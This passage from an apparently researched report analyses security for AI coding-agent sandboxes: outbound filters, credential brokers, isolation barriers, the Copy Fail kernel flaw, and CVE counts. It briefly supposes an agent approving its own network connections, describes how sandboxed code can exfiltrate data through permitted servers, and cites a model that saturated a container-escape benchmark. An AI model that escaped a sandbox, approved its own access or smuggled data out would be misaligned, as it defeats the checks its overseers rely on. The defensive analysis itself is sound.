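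Docker's staff found the ICMP flaw, and an outside researcher, Sophie Lemos, found the one in name lookups. A test on a new sandbox would have revealed the lookup flaw but not the ICMP flaw. Like the port that reopened after a restart, the missing ICMP rule shows that developers need to repeat their network tests after restarting the daemon.

The third flaw, in Vercel Sandbox, is the hardest to fix because the sandbox contacted only an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports research that the security startup AIR published in October. Code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate. While checking the certificate, the server would contact a destination of the attacker's choice and pass on the data. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix. AIR had found no attacks but could not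 rule them out.

Vercel took its filter seriously. Its bug bounty programme that summer had a million-dollar reward pool and listed a breach of the network boundary as a separate target, even if the attacker never left the microVM. The programme's closing date was 1 September, about six weeks before AIR published a flaw that appeared to be longstanding.

Filters that decrypt a connection and start a new one would probably not pass on such a certificate, but they still can't control what a permitted server does with an ordinary request. Ghosh cites the public proxy for Go packages, which fetches code from whatever host a package name indicates. If Dana permits the proxy, the agent can use it to send project data to a host that is not on the list. Code-sharing sites have a simpler version of the problem, because an attacker can have an account there.

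The length of the list therefore matters less than what each permitted server will do for its callers. A private package mirror that serves only packages approved by the team is safer than a public one that fetches packages on request. A team that uses a private mirror would also have to remove the public registries from the list, or hostile code could use those instead.

### What a broker cannot do

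Hostile code can misuse a key through the broker without reading it, as with malicious kits. Kenney and colleagues rate the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt at 25 without the vault and 4 with it. The vault lowers their rating for indirect prompt injection less, from 25 to 12, because injection changes what the agent does with its access, whether or not the agent can read the key.

The most reliable limit is the credential's own scope, since the provider enforces it even if the broker fails. Some brokers can narrow access too. According to LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, a developer can let code in a sandbox call the company's LangSmith service with either all the permissions the caller can delegate or an explicit list of permissions. The list takes longer to write, but it doesn't grow when the developer's account gains new rights.

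If a credential grants more access than the task needs, the broker can restrict its use with rules about request methods and paths. For the checkout repair, it could allow requests that read the shop's repository or open a pull request, and refuse those that delete anything or change the repository's settings. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path and structure of each request in ordinary code outside the model.

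Such rules work less well if an API puts the important details in the request body. GitHub's GraphQL API, for example, receives all its operations at one address. A Git push also names its branch in the body, so a rule on the path can distinguish a push from a fetch but cannot protect the main branch. Dana would have to set that protection on GitHub, or the broker would need to parse both formats.

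Quotas limit damage from requests that are individually acceptable, such as calls to a model. If hostile code spent $50 an hour through the broker and Dana noticed after three days, the bill would be $3,600. A limit of $5 an hour would reduce it to $360, and a limit of $20 a day to $60. The daily limit saves more here, but it could also stop a legitimate job partway through. A spending quota does not control what data the requests contain.

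Dana also needs a quick way to stop a credential from being used. Docker Sandboxes applies a change to a single sandbox's secret immediately, but applies a change to a global secret only to sandboxes created afterwards. If Dana suspects misuse, revoking the key at the provider is safer than replacing it in Docker's store, because a running sandbox may keep using the old key after it is replaced.

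Human approval is best reserved for rare actions that are hard to undo. Kenney and colleagues suggest requiring it for actions such as deletion, publication, bulk exports and expensive calls. In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted destination waits up to two minutes for an answer from the host machine and fails if none arrives. An agent working overnight with nobody there to answer would lose those connections, so the developer has to choose the permitted destinations in advance.

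The agent must also be unable to answer approval requests on the user's behalf. Code inside Tracekit Box's microVM can't access the approval command, but the daemon accepts requests from any host process running under the same account as the daemon. If an orchestrating agent on the host can open a shell under that account, it can approve its own connections. Ghosh advises running the agent under a different account.

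## The barrier between sandbox and host

The credential broker and the outbound filter run on the host, so they only work while the barrier around the agent's processes keeps hostile code inside the sandbox. Programs get files, memory and network connections from a kernel through system calls, and Linux has more than 300 of these. A flaw in the code behind any of them may let the caller take over the kernel, so security depends heavily on whether the agent's calls go to the host's kernel or a separate one.

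### Five kinds of barrier

| Barrier | Kernel that runs the agent's code | Interface exposed to that code | What one flaw in the interface can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's | Most of the host's system calls | Root on the host, and with it every other sandbox there |
| Hardened container | The host's | Fewer system calls, with fewer rights | The same, if the flaw is in a part that the settings leave open |
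| System container (Sysbox) | The host's | Most of the host's system calls, though root in the container is an ordinary account on the host | The same, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel | Control of that program, which can make only some calls to the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own guest kernel | Virtual devices, and host services such as file sharing | The rights of the host program behind the device or service |

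Sysbox lets a container run software that normally needs a whole machine, such as a Docker Engine, without privileged mode. gVisor answers most system calls itself and passes few of them to the host kernel. In a microVM, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. Docker relies on this isolation in Docker Sandboxes, where the agent can become administrator inside the virtual machine.

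In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products in their default configurations on one Linux server. They also counted the flaws published between May 2024 and May 2026 for each product's engine, the software that provides the isolation.

| Product and engine | Barrier | Host details leaked, out of 28 checks | Published engine flaws | Flaws that could lead to an escape |
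|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona, self-hosted (runc) | Container | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts exclude the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Code in a container can try to exploit any of these flaws that an unprivileged program can reach. It can also read the kernel version, and Daytona's container revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks.

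Libkrun's zero is weak evidence of safety. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so probably few people have looked for flaws. They left it out of their ranking for this reason.

MicroVM products also differ in how well they contain an attacker who exploits a flaw and in how quickly they apply fixes. Filters restrict Firecracker to 55 kinds of system call on the host and gVisor to 84, so an attacker who took over either program would still have limited access to the host's kernel. Microsandbox had no such filter. Arrakis had not updated Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, so it lacked every fix released in the following 15 months.

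### What each hardening setting removes

A container cannot get its own kernel, but its settings can reduce what hostile code may ask of the host's.

| Setting | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No privileged mode | Direct access to host devices, and the loss of Docker's default security profiles | Ordinary system calls |
| Capabilities dropped | Root's special powers, such as changing network settings | Everything an ordinary account can do |
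| System-call filter | Calls and socket types that the agent does not need | Flaws behind the permitted calls |
| User namespace | The match between root in the container and root on the host | Kernel flaws that ignore account rights |
| Read-only root file system | Changes to the sandbox's own programs | The workspace and temporary directories, which have to stay writable |
| Resource limits | The ability to use up the host's memory, processor time or process numbers | Theft of data, and escape |

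Docker's default filter blocks only 44 system calls, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. Operators can block more, but the more they block, the more ordinary development work fails. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), written by a community expert in its Docker Captain programme, points out that an agent has good reasons to install packages and build images. Strict hardening therefore suits a preset that already contains every tool the agent needs.

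Privileged mode removes many of the protections in the table. The self-hosted Daytona version in the study started every sandbox in that mode, which ruled out the system-call filter, AppArmor, user namespaces and a setting that stops programs from gaining new privileges. Operators could not restore them without changing Daytona's source code. The runner also had no field to limit the number of processes.

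*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that a frontier model has saturated its public benchmark of misconfigured and flawed containers. This result does not extend to hardened, patched containers.

### Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that tested these differences in practice. It affected most Linux distributions and dated from kernel 4.14, released in 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori, who used AI-assisted analysis. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) marks the flaw as actively exploited.

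The flaw was in an interface to the kernel's encryption functions. It let an unprivileged process change the kernel's in-memory copies of files (the page cache), even for files that the process could only read. The files on disk stayed the same, but programs that used the cached copies got the altered versions.

A host and its containers share one page cache. According to Docker (2026), an attacker who altered file contents in this cache could become root inside a container. The altered contents were also visible to the host and to other containers that used the same file, as containers started from the same image often do. The attack needed no special privileges because Docker's default profiles permitted the interface it used.

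Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that Copy Fail fully affected ordinary containers, affected microVMs only through the guest kernel, and hardly affected gVisor. In Docker Sandboxes, an attacker could have become root in a virtual machine where the agent already had administrator rights.

Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the kernel flaw affected its hosted service. Daytona was already moving its runners to a newer kernel, but some still had an affected one, and on those its staff could trigger the flaw from inside a sandbox. Where several customers shared a runner, one customer's sandbox could alter cached files that another's would read.

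Daytona did not observe an escape to the runner, and the Sysbox boundary held in its tests. Its logs contained no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Within 12 hours of the disclosure, it had patched every affected runner or disabled the faulty kernel module. It also replaced the runners' credentials and paused new sign-ups until it had finished, to keep attackers from opening accounts to get onto shared machines.

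The fact that no escape was found is only partly reassuring. Daytona tested only its own configuration, for a few hours, while Docker describes a more general problem in which the host itself reads altered files. Customers were also exposed to one another without any escape because they shared a kernel.

**Docker Engine's mitigations.** Many Linux distributions had no kernel patch ready at the time of disclosure, so Docker tried to block access to the faulty interface. Version 29.4.2, released on 1 May, used the system-call filter for this. Programs can open a socket through a modern system call, whose arguments the filter can read, or through an older one, whose arguments it cannot read because they are passed indirectly. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, which cut off network access for many 32-bit programs, including game servers.

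Version 29.4.3, released on 6 May, allowed the older call again and moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux. These two security modules act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. Docker also fixed a bug that kept an old AppArmor profile in force until the next reboot, even after an upgrade and daemon restart.

Docker tells users in its post that version 29.4.3 is enough to end their exposure, but later concedes that the older call remains open on systems without either module. Its SELinux rule works only if the operator has turned on SELinux support in the daemon. The new profiles would not have protected a privileged container either. Docker calls the kernel patch "the real fix", but Ubuntu had not released one when Docker published the post on 27 May.

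*Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-80521, which lets an unprivileged process in a standard container become root on the host. Kernel developers fixed it on 6 August, and a security company published a working exploit on 22 September. Ubuntu 26.04 was still vulnerable the next day. Docker could block the encryption interface behind Copy Fail because few programs need it, but this flaw is in the handling of Unix sockets, which ordinary software uses constantly, so a filter that blocked them would break too much. On a shared kernel, the operator's main defence is to patch quickly, but Ubuntu users had no patch to install in the weeks between the kernel fix and the exploit.

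### Many tenants on one cluster

Companies that run sandboxes for many users often use Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent.

The operator selects either gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine. Each session gets a new sandbox, because files planted in a reused one could reach the next user. In the example configuration, the code runs without root privileges or Linux capabilities, on a read-only root file system, with one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of storage. The sandbox holds no Kubernetes credential and normally has no internet access. The cluster separately rejects any request to use privileged mode or mount a host directory, so a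 mistake in one sandbox's settings does not expose the host.

The main cloud providers differ in how much of this isolation they supply. Google offers managed gVisor sandboxes and keeps some ready, so a new one is available in under a second. Microsoft offers Kata virtual machines. Amazon's customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves, and Copy Fail showed that they may have little time to do so.

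Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or overhead, and lists flaws in the isolation software as a remaining risk. The design is for agents that manage clusters and run short scripts. A coding agent that builds a large project would need two of the limits relaxed, because it would need more memory and at least a package mirror.

### What the barriers cost

Isolating a plain container adds almost nothing to its start-up time. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Khan, 2026) ran each test 50 times and found that creating the namespaces took 8 to 10 milliseconds, less than 1.5 percent of the total. Containers took 2.69 times as long to start on Docker Desktop for macOS as on native Linux. Docker Desktop runs them in a virtual machine, but some of the difference may come from the hardware, because the Linux tests used cloud servers and the macOS tests used a developer's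 workstation.

Ghosh puts the boot time of Firecracker microVMs in the low hundreds of milliseconds, somewhat above the 125 milliseconds Anthropic quotes. Neither figure applies to Docker Sandboxes, which uses Docker's own virtual machine software. The Docker Captain gives no start-up time for it but warns that the delay adds up for anyone creating dozens of sandboxes a minute.

In the same post, one image build of a real website took 1 minute 44.6 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.6 seconds in the sandbox, a difference the post treats as noise. The machine was apparently a Mac, where ordinary Docker also uses a virtual machine, so the test probably compared one virtual machine with another. At the end of the build, a component failed because it was built for a different memory page size, and finding the fix took half an hour.

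gVisor slows down some operations more than others. *Caging the Agents*, a description of a healthcare company's agents, gives approximate figures. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new network connection, which hardly matters when a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Sequential file reads took 20 to 40 percent longer. That was acceptable for agents that mostly wait for a model, but a coding agent that searches a large repository or compiles it would notice. *Sandlock* (2026) adds that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may handle differently.

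Memory is a greater problem for virtual machines, because their memory allocation is slow to grow and shrink. *ParaCell* (2026) sampled Claude Code's memory use once a second during programming tasks and found short, steep peaks. It cites earlier work in which peaks reached 15.4 times the average within one or two seconds. An agent that averaged 500 MB would need 7.7 GB at such a peak, so ten virtual machines that each kept their peak memory would hold 77 GB while using an average of 5 GB in total. Containers on one kernel can share spare memory more easily.

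Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine and would have to run microVMs inside it. *ParaCell* cites up to a 4.3-fold drop in throughput for programs that read and write heavily when microVMs are nested this way. This does not affect Dana's laptop, but it could determine whether a team that runs hundreds of agents on rented servers chooses microVMs.

### Convenience and the SideKernel study

Even a strong barrier does not protect people who find the sandbox too much trouble to use. In the survey by Prasakis, seven people had stopped using a sandbox, and six of them felt the security was not worth the effort. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered using one. Current and former users complained most about setting up the environment again, getting ports to work and sharing files.

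Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, to address these complaints. In October 2026, Prasakis compared it with four similar products on 23 tasks, such as editing a shared file from both the host and the sandbox, opening a port on a running sandbox, and keeping installed packages after a restart. A product passed a task if it had a built-in way to do it, however awkward.

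| Product | File sharing (9 tasks) | Network (5 tasks) | Environment (9 tasks) | Total (23 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A fifth product, VibeBox, would not run on either of two Macs.

Prasakis recorded friction separately, defining it as three or more extra actions. To bring another file into Docker Sandboxes, for example, a user has to open a new terminal, remember the sandbox's name, work out the destination path and type a command. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM require users to declare every port before the sandbox starts. None of the five products notified programs in the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a development server in the sandbox might not reload after a user edits a page.

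The tie for first place is not very reliable. The study's definition of the file-import task rules out commands on the host, yet three products, including Docker Sandboxes, passed by using one. On the other hand, Docker Sandboxes failed the tasks of pasting images into the sandbox and copying text out, though Docker's current documentation describes ways to do both. Prasakis discloses being both the developer and the only tester.

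The study did not measure speed or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. SideKernel also trades some security for convenience by making every port that opens in the sandbox available on the host's loopback address without the user's approval. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could expose a service this way. Docker Sandboxes requires more work to make a port available, but it was the only product that showed users which domains the sandbox had looked up.

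### Requests that the barrier is meant to allow

The barrier between sandbox and host blocks only access that nobody has granted. If a user mounts their whole home directory as writable, a microVM's file server will give the agent the user's SSH keys and save the agent's changes to the user's shell settings. The barrier is still working as designed, and a stronger virtual machine would allow the same access. A plain container would expose the same files by a different route.

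An open control API lets a caller bypass the barrier from the host side. The caller can have the daemon create a sandbox that mounts much of the host filesystem, or open a terminal in an existing sandbox.

Shared services also add code to the barrier, and that code can contain flaws, such as the one in Docker Sandboxes' file sharing on macOS. Each extra mount, forwarded socket or local MCP server gives code in the sandbox another host program to attack.

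For Dana, who runs unfamiliar packages on a Linux laptop, a microVM is worth the memory it uses, mainly because it makes the next kernel flaw much less urgent. But a hardened container with only a copy of the shop's code would usually be safer than a microVM with her home directory mounted, because an attacker in the microVM could read her keys without the working kernel exploit needed to get them from the container.

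## Which design choices fail most often

The most common flaws in Docker Sandboxes, six of its 13 known CVEs, are in the host programs that handle files, paths and settings a sandbox can influence. On other platforms, the most common flaw is a control service that does not properly check who is calling it, which accounts for nine of 20 cases. Both samples are small, and neither measures how often real attacks succeed.

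### Docker Sandboxes

The count follows four rules:

1. It includes every CVE found for Docker Sandboxes up to 5 December 2026. stack.watch lists 12 of them, the latest dated 12 November. The thirteenth is CVE-2026-136998, which SC Media covered in December.
2. Each CVE counts once, even if it affects several products. As Imperva's *WP CopyEscape* notes, CVE-2026-17106 covers the copy commands of both Docker and Docker Sandboxes. It appears only in this first count.
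3. Each CVE goes to the part whose failure made the attack possible, whatever the attacker gained.
4. If two parts qualify, the CVE goes to the one that the fix changed. A malicious kit triggered CVE-2026-136998, for example, but Docker fixed it in the credential proxy.

| Part that failed | CVEs (all numbered CVE-2026-) | Count | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-side handling of files, paths and settings | 77179, 79994, 103916, 17106, 18171, 121614 | 6 | 7.7 |
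| Credential brokering and approval | 105452, 105570, 136998 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Outbound filter | 12039, 12539 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Control daemon's state and ports | 126329, 126330 | 2 | 4.9 |

The averages use stack.watch's scores and Docker's own 5.6 for CVE-2026-136998. Using the 8.2 that Faisal reports from Endor Labs instead would raise the credential average to 6.9, still below the host-side average. Host-side flaws are the most common kind in this product and also the most severe, with the three highest scores.

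Sorting by the databases' weakness labels would hide this pattern. The six host-side flaws have four different labels on stack.watch, which files CVE-2026-77179 under "insecure temporary file". CESNET classes the same flaw as improper link resolution, which fits its description better. According to stack.watch, an entry may be listed under another product's name, so a repeat count would also need to cover Docker Engine and its libraries.

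Some of the assignments are debatable. CVE-2026-126329, in which a root process trusted directories that another user controlled, could also count as host-side path handling, which would raise that group to seven. Within that group, CVE-2026-17106 could instead count as a library flaw, CVE-2026-121614 as a Git problem and CVE-2026-79994 as an exposed host service. The group would lose its sole lead only if all three moved, which would leave it tied with credential brokering at three.

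A more serious objection is that the ranking could be due to chance, so the CVEs alone don't establish it. If each of the 13 flaws were equally likely to fall in any of the four parts, at least one part would still have six or more about 32 percent of the time.

Security fixes without a CVE also give some evidence of which design choices fail most often. Docker's release notes for versions 0.51.0 to 0.54.0 describe at least 12 security changes that match none of the 13 CVEs. Docker assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, as its record for the name-lookup flaw shows, so it normally decides which fixes get one.

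| Part | Security changes without a matching CVE | Changes | Total with CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-side handling of files, paths and settings | Saved mounts that lead elsewhere, overwritten diagnostic files, Git filters run during kit signing, unsafe SSH settings, credential tools found through the project directory, lost file permissions on Windows | 6 | 12 |
| Credential brokering and approval | Custom secrets without a destination | 1 | 4 |
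| Outbound filter | An empty sandbox name that changed rules for every sandbox, rules that depended on upper and lower case | 2 | 4 |
| Control daemon's state and ports | The open Git port, unchecked socket ownership, deletion of a sandbox that had taken another's name | 3 | 5 |

The host-side group still has the most flaws, with 12 of 25. Under the same assumption as before, at least one part would have 12 or more by chance about 4 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because flaws of one kind tend to turn up together, since a developer who finds one unsafe link will usually look for others. Release notes also describe each change in only a line or two, and some of these weaknesses may never have allowed a practical attack.

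### Other platforms

The second count covers products that run agents or manage the containers agents use, but not Docker Sandboxes, operating system kernels or isolation engines such as gVisor. It includes only flaws with a CVE or GitHub advisory number, which excludes those known only from a company's notice or press reports, such as Daytona's credential exposure and the certificate channel in Vercel Sandbox.

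| What failed | Flaws | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The check on who is calling | OpenCode (CVE-2026-22812), FastGPT (CVE-2026-42302), Cua (CVE-2026-86121), AutoAgent (CVE-2026-86124), Ruflo (CVE-2026-59726), Arcane (CVE-2026-23944), DeepSeek Harness (CVE-2026-82533), OpenAgents Workspace (CVE-2026-108739), Docker Desktop (CVE-2025-9074) | 9 |
| The check on what an accepted request may do | OpenClaw (CVE-2026-27002 and GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9), OpenHands (CVE-2026-33718), Daytona (CVE-2026-54319), Docker Desktop (CVE-2025-10657) | 5 |
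| Host-side handling of files, paths and settings | Docker Engine (CVE-2026-41568 and CVE-2026-135124), Claude Code (CVE-2026-25725) | 3 |
| The web interface or its access settings | OpenCode (CVE-2026-22813), Daytona (CVE-2026-54321) | 2 |
| The credential proxy | Coder (GHSA-84rm-42xw-mx52) | 1 |

OpenAgents Workspace let anyone list all its workspaces without logging in. According to GCVE's *CWE-306*, a list of vulnerabilities caused by missing authentication, the response included each workspace's API key for a browser service, its creator's email address and its members. According to Docker's security announcements, CVE-2025-10657 caused Docker Desktop to ignore a restriction on the use of a Docker socket.

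Seven of the nine flaws in the first row required no credentials in the affected configuration. The other two, in Arcane and DeepSeek Harness, involved checks that failed, and the group would still be the largest without them.

The nine flaws are spread across nine of the 15 products in the table, so they do not all come from one careless developer. They also tend to be severe. Six have scores in the records described earlier, and the lowest score is 8.8 out of 10.

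The sample still can't show that missing authentication is the main problem across the industry, because the cases came from searches, and a server that accepts commands from anyone is easy to find and describe. GCVE lists 5,030 records under this weakness type, for products ranging from industrial controllers to an LED drinking cup, so a full count would require sorting all of them and then doing the same for every other weakness type.

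There are also counterexamples. The one 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Openhands package* (2026) describes a flaw that only a logged-in user could exploit. Daytona's CVE-2026-54319 counts as a flaw here, although Daytona maintains that nobody could have exploited it in a released version.

Design differences probably explain part of the gap between the counts. Docker Sandboxes clients reach their daemon through a local socket, while many of the programs in the second count listened on a network port. An open port is an obvious flaw, so researchers tend to report it first. Once a platform restricts access to its control API, researchers have more reason to examine its file sharing and credential proxy, where flaws are harder to find.

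### Failures that recur across parts

Four kinds of failure appear in more than one component, and together they cover 12 of the 13 Docker Sandboxes CVEs. A flaw can belong to more than one kind.

| Failure | Docker Sandboxes (CVE-2026-) | Other platforms | A test that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform makes a decision once and does not apply it again | 12539, 126330, 136998 | Daytona (CVE-2026-54321) | Repeat the original test after a restart, an update and a withdrawal of access |
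| Two components read the same name differently | 105570, 17106 | Daytona (CVE-2026-54319) | Give both components unusual names and compare the results |
| Only one layer enforces a restriction | 18171, 12039 | – | Attempt the forbidden action through every other path and protocol |
| A trusted host program acts on untrusted content | 77179, 79994, 103916, 17106, 121614, 126329 | Docker Engine (CVE-2026-41568), Claude Code (CVE-2026-25725) | List the host programs that read shared files or settings, and test each with hostile ones |

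Docker's missing ICMP rule, the reopened port and the redirected API keys all arose after the platform had made a correct decision but applied it only once. This may explain why ordinary testing on a fresh installation misses such flaws.

The usual fix is to check the current decision each time it is needed. Keeping copies in several places is riskier, because a programmer who adds a new way to change the decision must remember to update every copy.

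**Two components interpret the same name differently.** The flaws of this kind involved a host name, a path in an archive and a reference to a storage volume. Each component could look correct when reviewed alone, so a test has to follow one value through both.

**Restrictions at one layer** can miss other routes. The read-only mount left a second path writable, and the list of permitted domains did not cover DNS lookups. A second layer would help only if it covered the missed route. For example, another read-only setting at the visible location would still have left the second path writable.

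The largest group of failures involves trusted programs that process untrusted content from the agent. These failures are also the hardest to prevent, because developers want their tools to read the agent's work. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports this pattern in almost every sandbox escape reproduced across four coding agents. Where possible, a platform can run the risky step inside the sandbox. If the step has to happen on the host, the program should ignore settings that name other programs to run, and should have only the rights the task needs.

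The remaining Docker Sandboxes flaw, CVE-2026-105452, resembles OpenClaw's second network flaw, because both programs rejected only the values that their developers had anticipated.

### Reporting bias

A vendor that publishes its flaws looks less secure than one that fixes them quietly. Docker published 13 CVEs for one young product between 18 June and 30 November 2026, each with a description and usually a range of affected versions. Many smaller projects don't have the staff to publish such records. A hosted service can fix its own servers without customers installing anything, so it has less reason to request a CVE number.

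The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. Docker published two CVEs in each of June, August, September and October, then five in November. The product may have become less safe, but it also gained features and attention over those months, and one discovery often leads to the next. A clean record, such as that of the microVM engine libkrun, may mean only that few people have looked.

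Researchers choose targets partly for the money or reputation a finding will bring. An escape to the host attracts more interest than a service that stays reachable on a local port, and Vercel's million-dollar bounty gave researchers a reason to study its network boundary. These incentives may inflate the count of host-side flaws in Docker Sandboxes. The count of nine flaws in caller authentication may instead reflect how easy they were to find.

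Recent flaws are also underrepresented. Docker fixed CVE-2026-5843 in Model Runner, its tool for running language models locally, in a version available since April 2026. According to heise's *Error in Docker Model Runner allows sandbox escape on macOS*, details became public only later. Some fixes vendors shipped in November may likewise get CVE records in 2027.

Even a complete list of flaws would not give a failure rate, which also depends on how many people use each feature and for how long. Nearly every session that edits a local project uses file sharing, while only some developers install third-party kits. A feature with six flaws and millions of hours of use may be more reliable than a rarely used feature with two.

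Severity scores do not solve this problem because each one describes the damage and conditions of a single attack, usually with little information about the user's own setup. The scores also vary with the scoring system.

### Reported flaws and observed attacks

No known attack has used any of the 13 Docker Sandboxes flaws, though the evidence varies. The Hacker News found no exploitation of the two September flaws or, later, of CVE-2026-136998. CISA entered "none" under exploitation for the two outbound-filter flaws and the read-only mount flaw. For the other seven, the only evidence is that no exploitation has been reported.

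CISA's ratings are useful for deciding what to patch first, but they can't rule out attacks that came later or went unnoticed. CISA rated CVE-2026-12039 about 72 minutes after its publication, and Docker's record still contained that first rating after an August update. CISA also rated the read-only flaw on the day of publication, according to MITRE's *Docker Sandboxes read-only runtime mount writable through its shared-export alias* (2026).

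Public demonstration code exists for some flaws, including CVE-2026-17106, according to NHS Digital's alert to health organisations, *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*. Such code shows that an attack works and makes it easier to repeat, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the attack against a victim.

Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw that both counts exclude, is the clearest case of real exploitation. heise reports that attackers were using it to gain root access. It lists the flaw as CVE-2026-31432, but Docker (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-31431. None of the reports described here links those attacks to a coding-agent sandbox.

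Some of the known criminal attacks on developers who use coding agents needed no flaw in a sandbox platform. The malicious package codexui-android and the prompt injections that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub used access that developers grant on purpose, so neither would appear in a count of CVEs. A platform could fix all 33 flaws in the two counts and still expose a mounted login file.

### The threat classes in *AI Sandboxes*

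*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, June 2026) offers another way to sort these flaws, describing each threat by its attacker, the attacker's path, the boundary crossed, the target, the impact and the control meant to stop it. The paper defines a sandbox more broadly than the makers of coding tools do, as a controlled experiment that produces evidence about an AI system, which might be a software agent, a robot or the controller of a water plant.

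The paper uses ten threat classes, T1 to T10. The following assignment of the 33 flaws is approximate because more than one kind of attacker could exploit some of them.

| Threat class | Docker Sandboxes | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| T1: misaligned or malicious system under test | 10 | 5 |
| T2: external attacker on the infrastructure | 1 | 12 |
| T3: compromised tenant or shared machine | 1 | 1 |
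| T4: insider who alters or selectively reports evidence | 0 | 0 |
| T5: compromised plugin, package or other dependency | 1 | 2 |
| T6: attacker on telemetry or links to physical equipment | 0 | 0 |
| T7: attacker who deceives sensors | 0 | 0 |
| T8: participant who games a benchmark | 0 | 0 |
| T9: privacy attacker or careless handler of data | 0 | 0 |
| T10: decision-maker who reads too much into a result | 0 | 0 |

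All the cases fall into four classes, which is unsurprising because several of the other classes concern sensors, industrial equipment or the reporting of test results. Threats with empty rows may still exist on coding platforms. For instance, an insider could alter an agent's logs without exploiting any flaw that would get a CVE.

The classes show the main difference between the two counts. In Docker Sandboxes, the usual attacker is code inside the sandbox, while on the other platforms it is usually someone outside who can reach a service. The classes are less useful for deciding which component to repair, because T1 includes all six host-side flaws, both flaws in the outbound filter and two in the credential broker.

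Singh and colleagues list isolation, system-call filters, patching and restricted network access among the controls against escape. They name kernel or hypervisor flaws and misconfiguration as the remaining risk. The flaws in Docker's copy commands and its host-side use of Git fit neither description well, because they were in ordinary programs that handled the sandbox's files from outside the virtual machine. A platform's developers would need to add those programs to the list of risks.

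The paper is stronger on evidence. It requires a record that a control was active during the run, which a configuration file can't provide. Such a record could have revealed that the ICMP rule was missing after Docker's daemon restarted. The paper also separates attacks that cause outside harm from those that corrupt the evidence. A platform can have both problems, as in CVE-2026-136998, where the key could leave the machine while the log showed an ordinary permitted connection.

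Singh and colleagues also propose a rule for combining evidence, with the grades absent, weak, moderate and strong. A claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the things it depends on:

strength of the claim = lowest grade among its necessary supports

A vendor's claim that hostile code cannot change host files outside the workspace would depend on the virtual machine, the file server, the copy command and the host's Git commands. If the evidence for the virtual machine is strong but the evidence for the copy command is weak, the whole claim is weakly supported, and more tests of the virtual machine would not help. Grading a claim by its weakest evidence does not show how likely an attack is, and strong evidence for all four parts would not prove that they are safe in combination.

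The paper also ranks 15 research challenges and puts the containment of tool-using agents fourteenth. This doesn't conflict with the counts of published flaws, because Singh and colleagues ranked the challenges by how many kinds of sandbox they affect, how badly they undermine a safety claim and how easily they go undetected in ordinary logs. They state that the order is not an empirical result.
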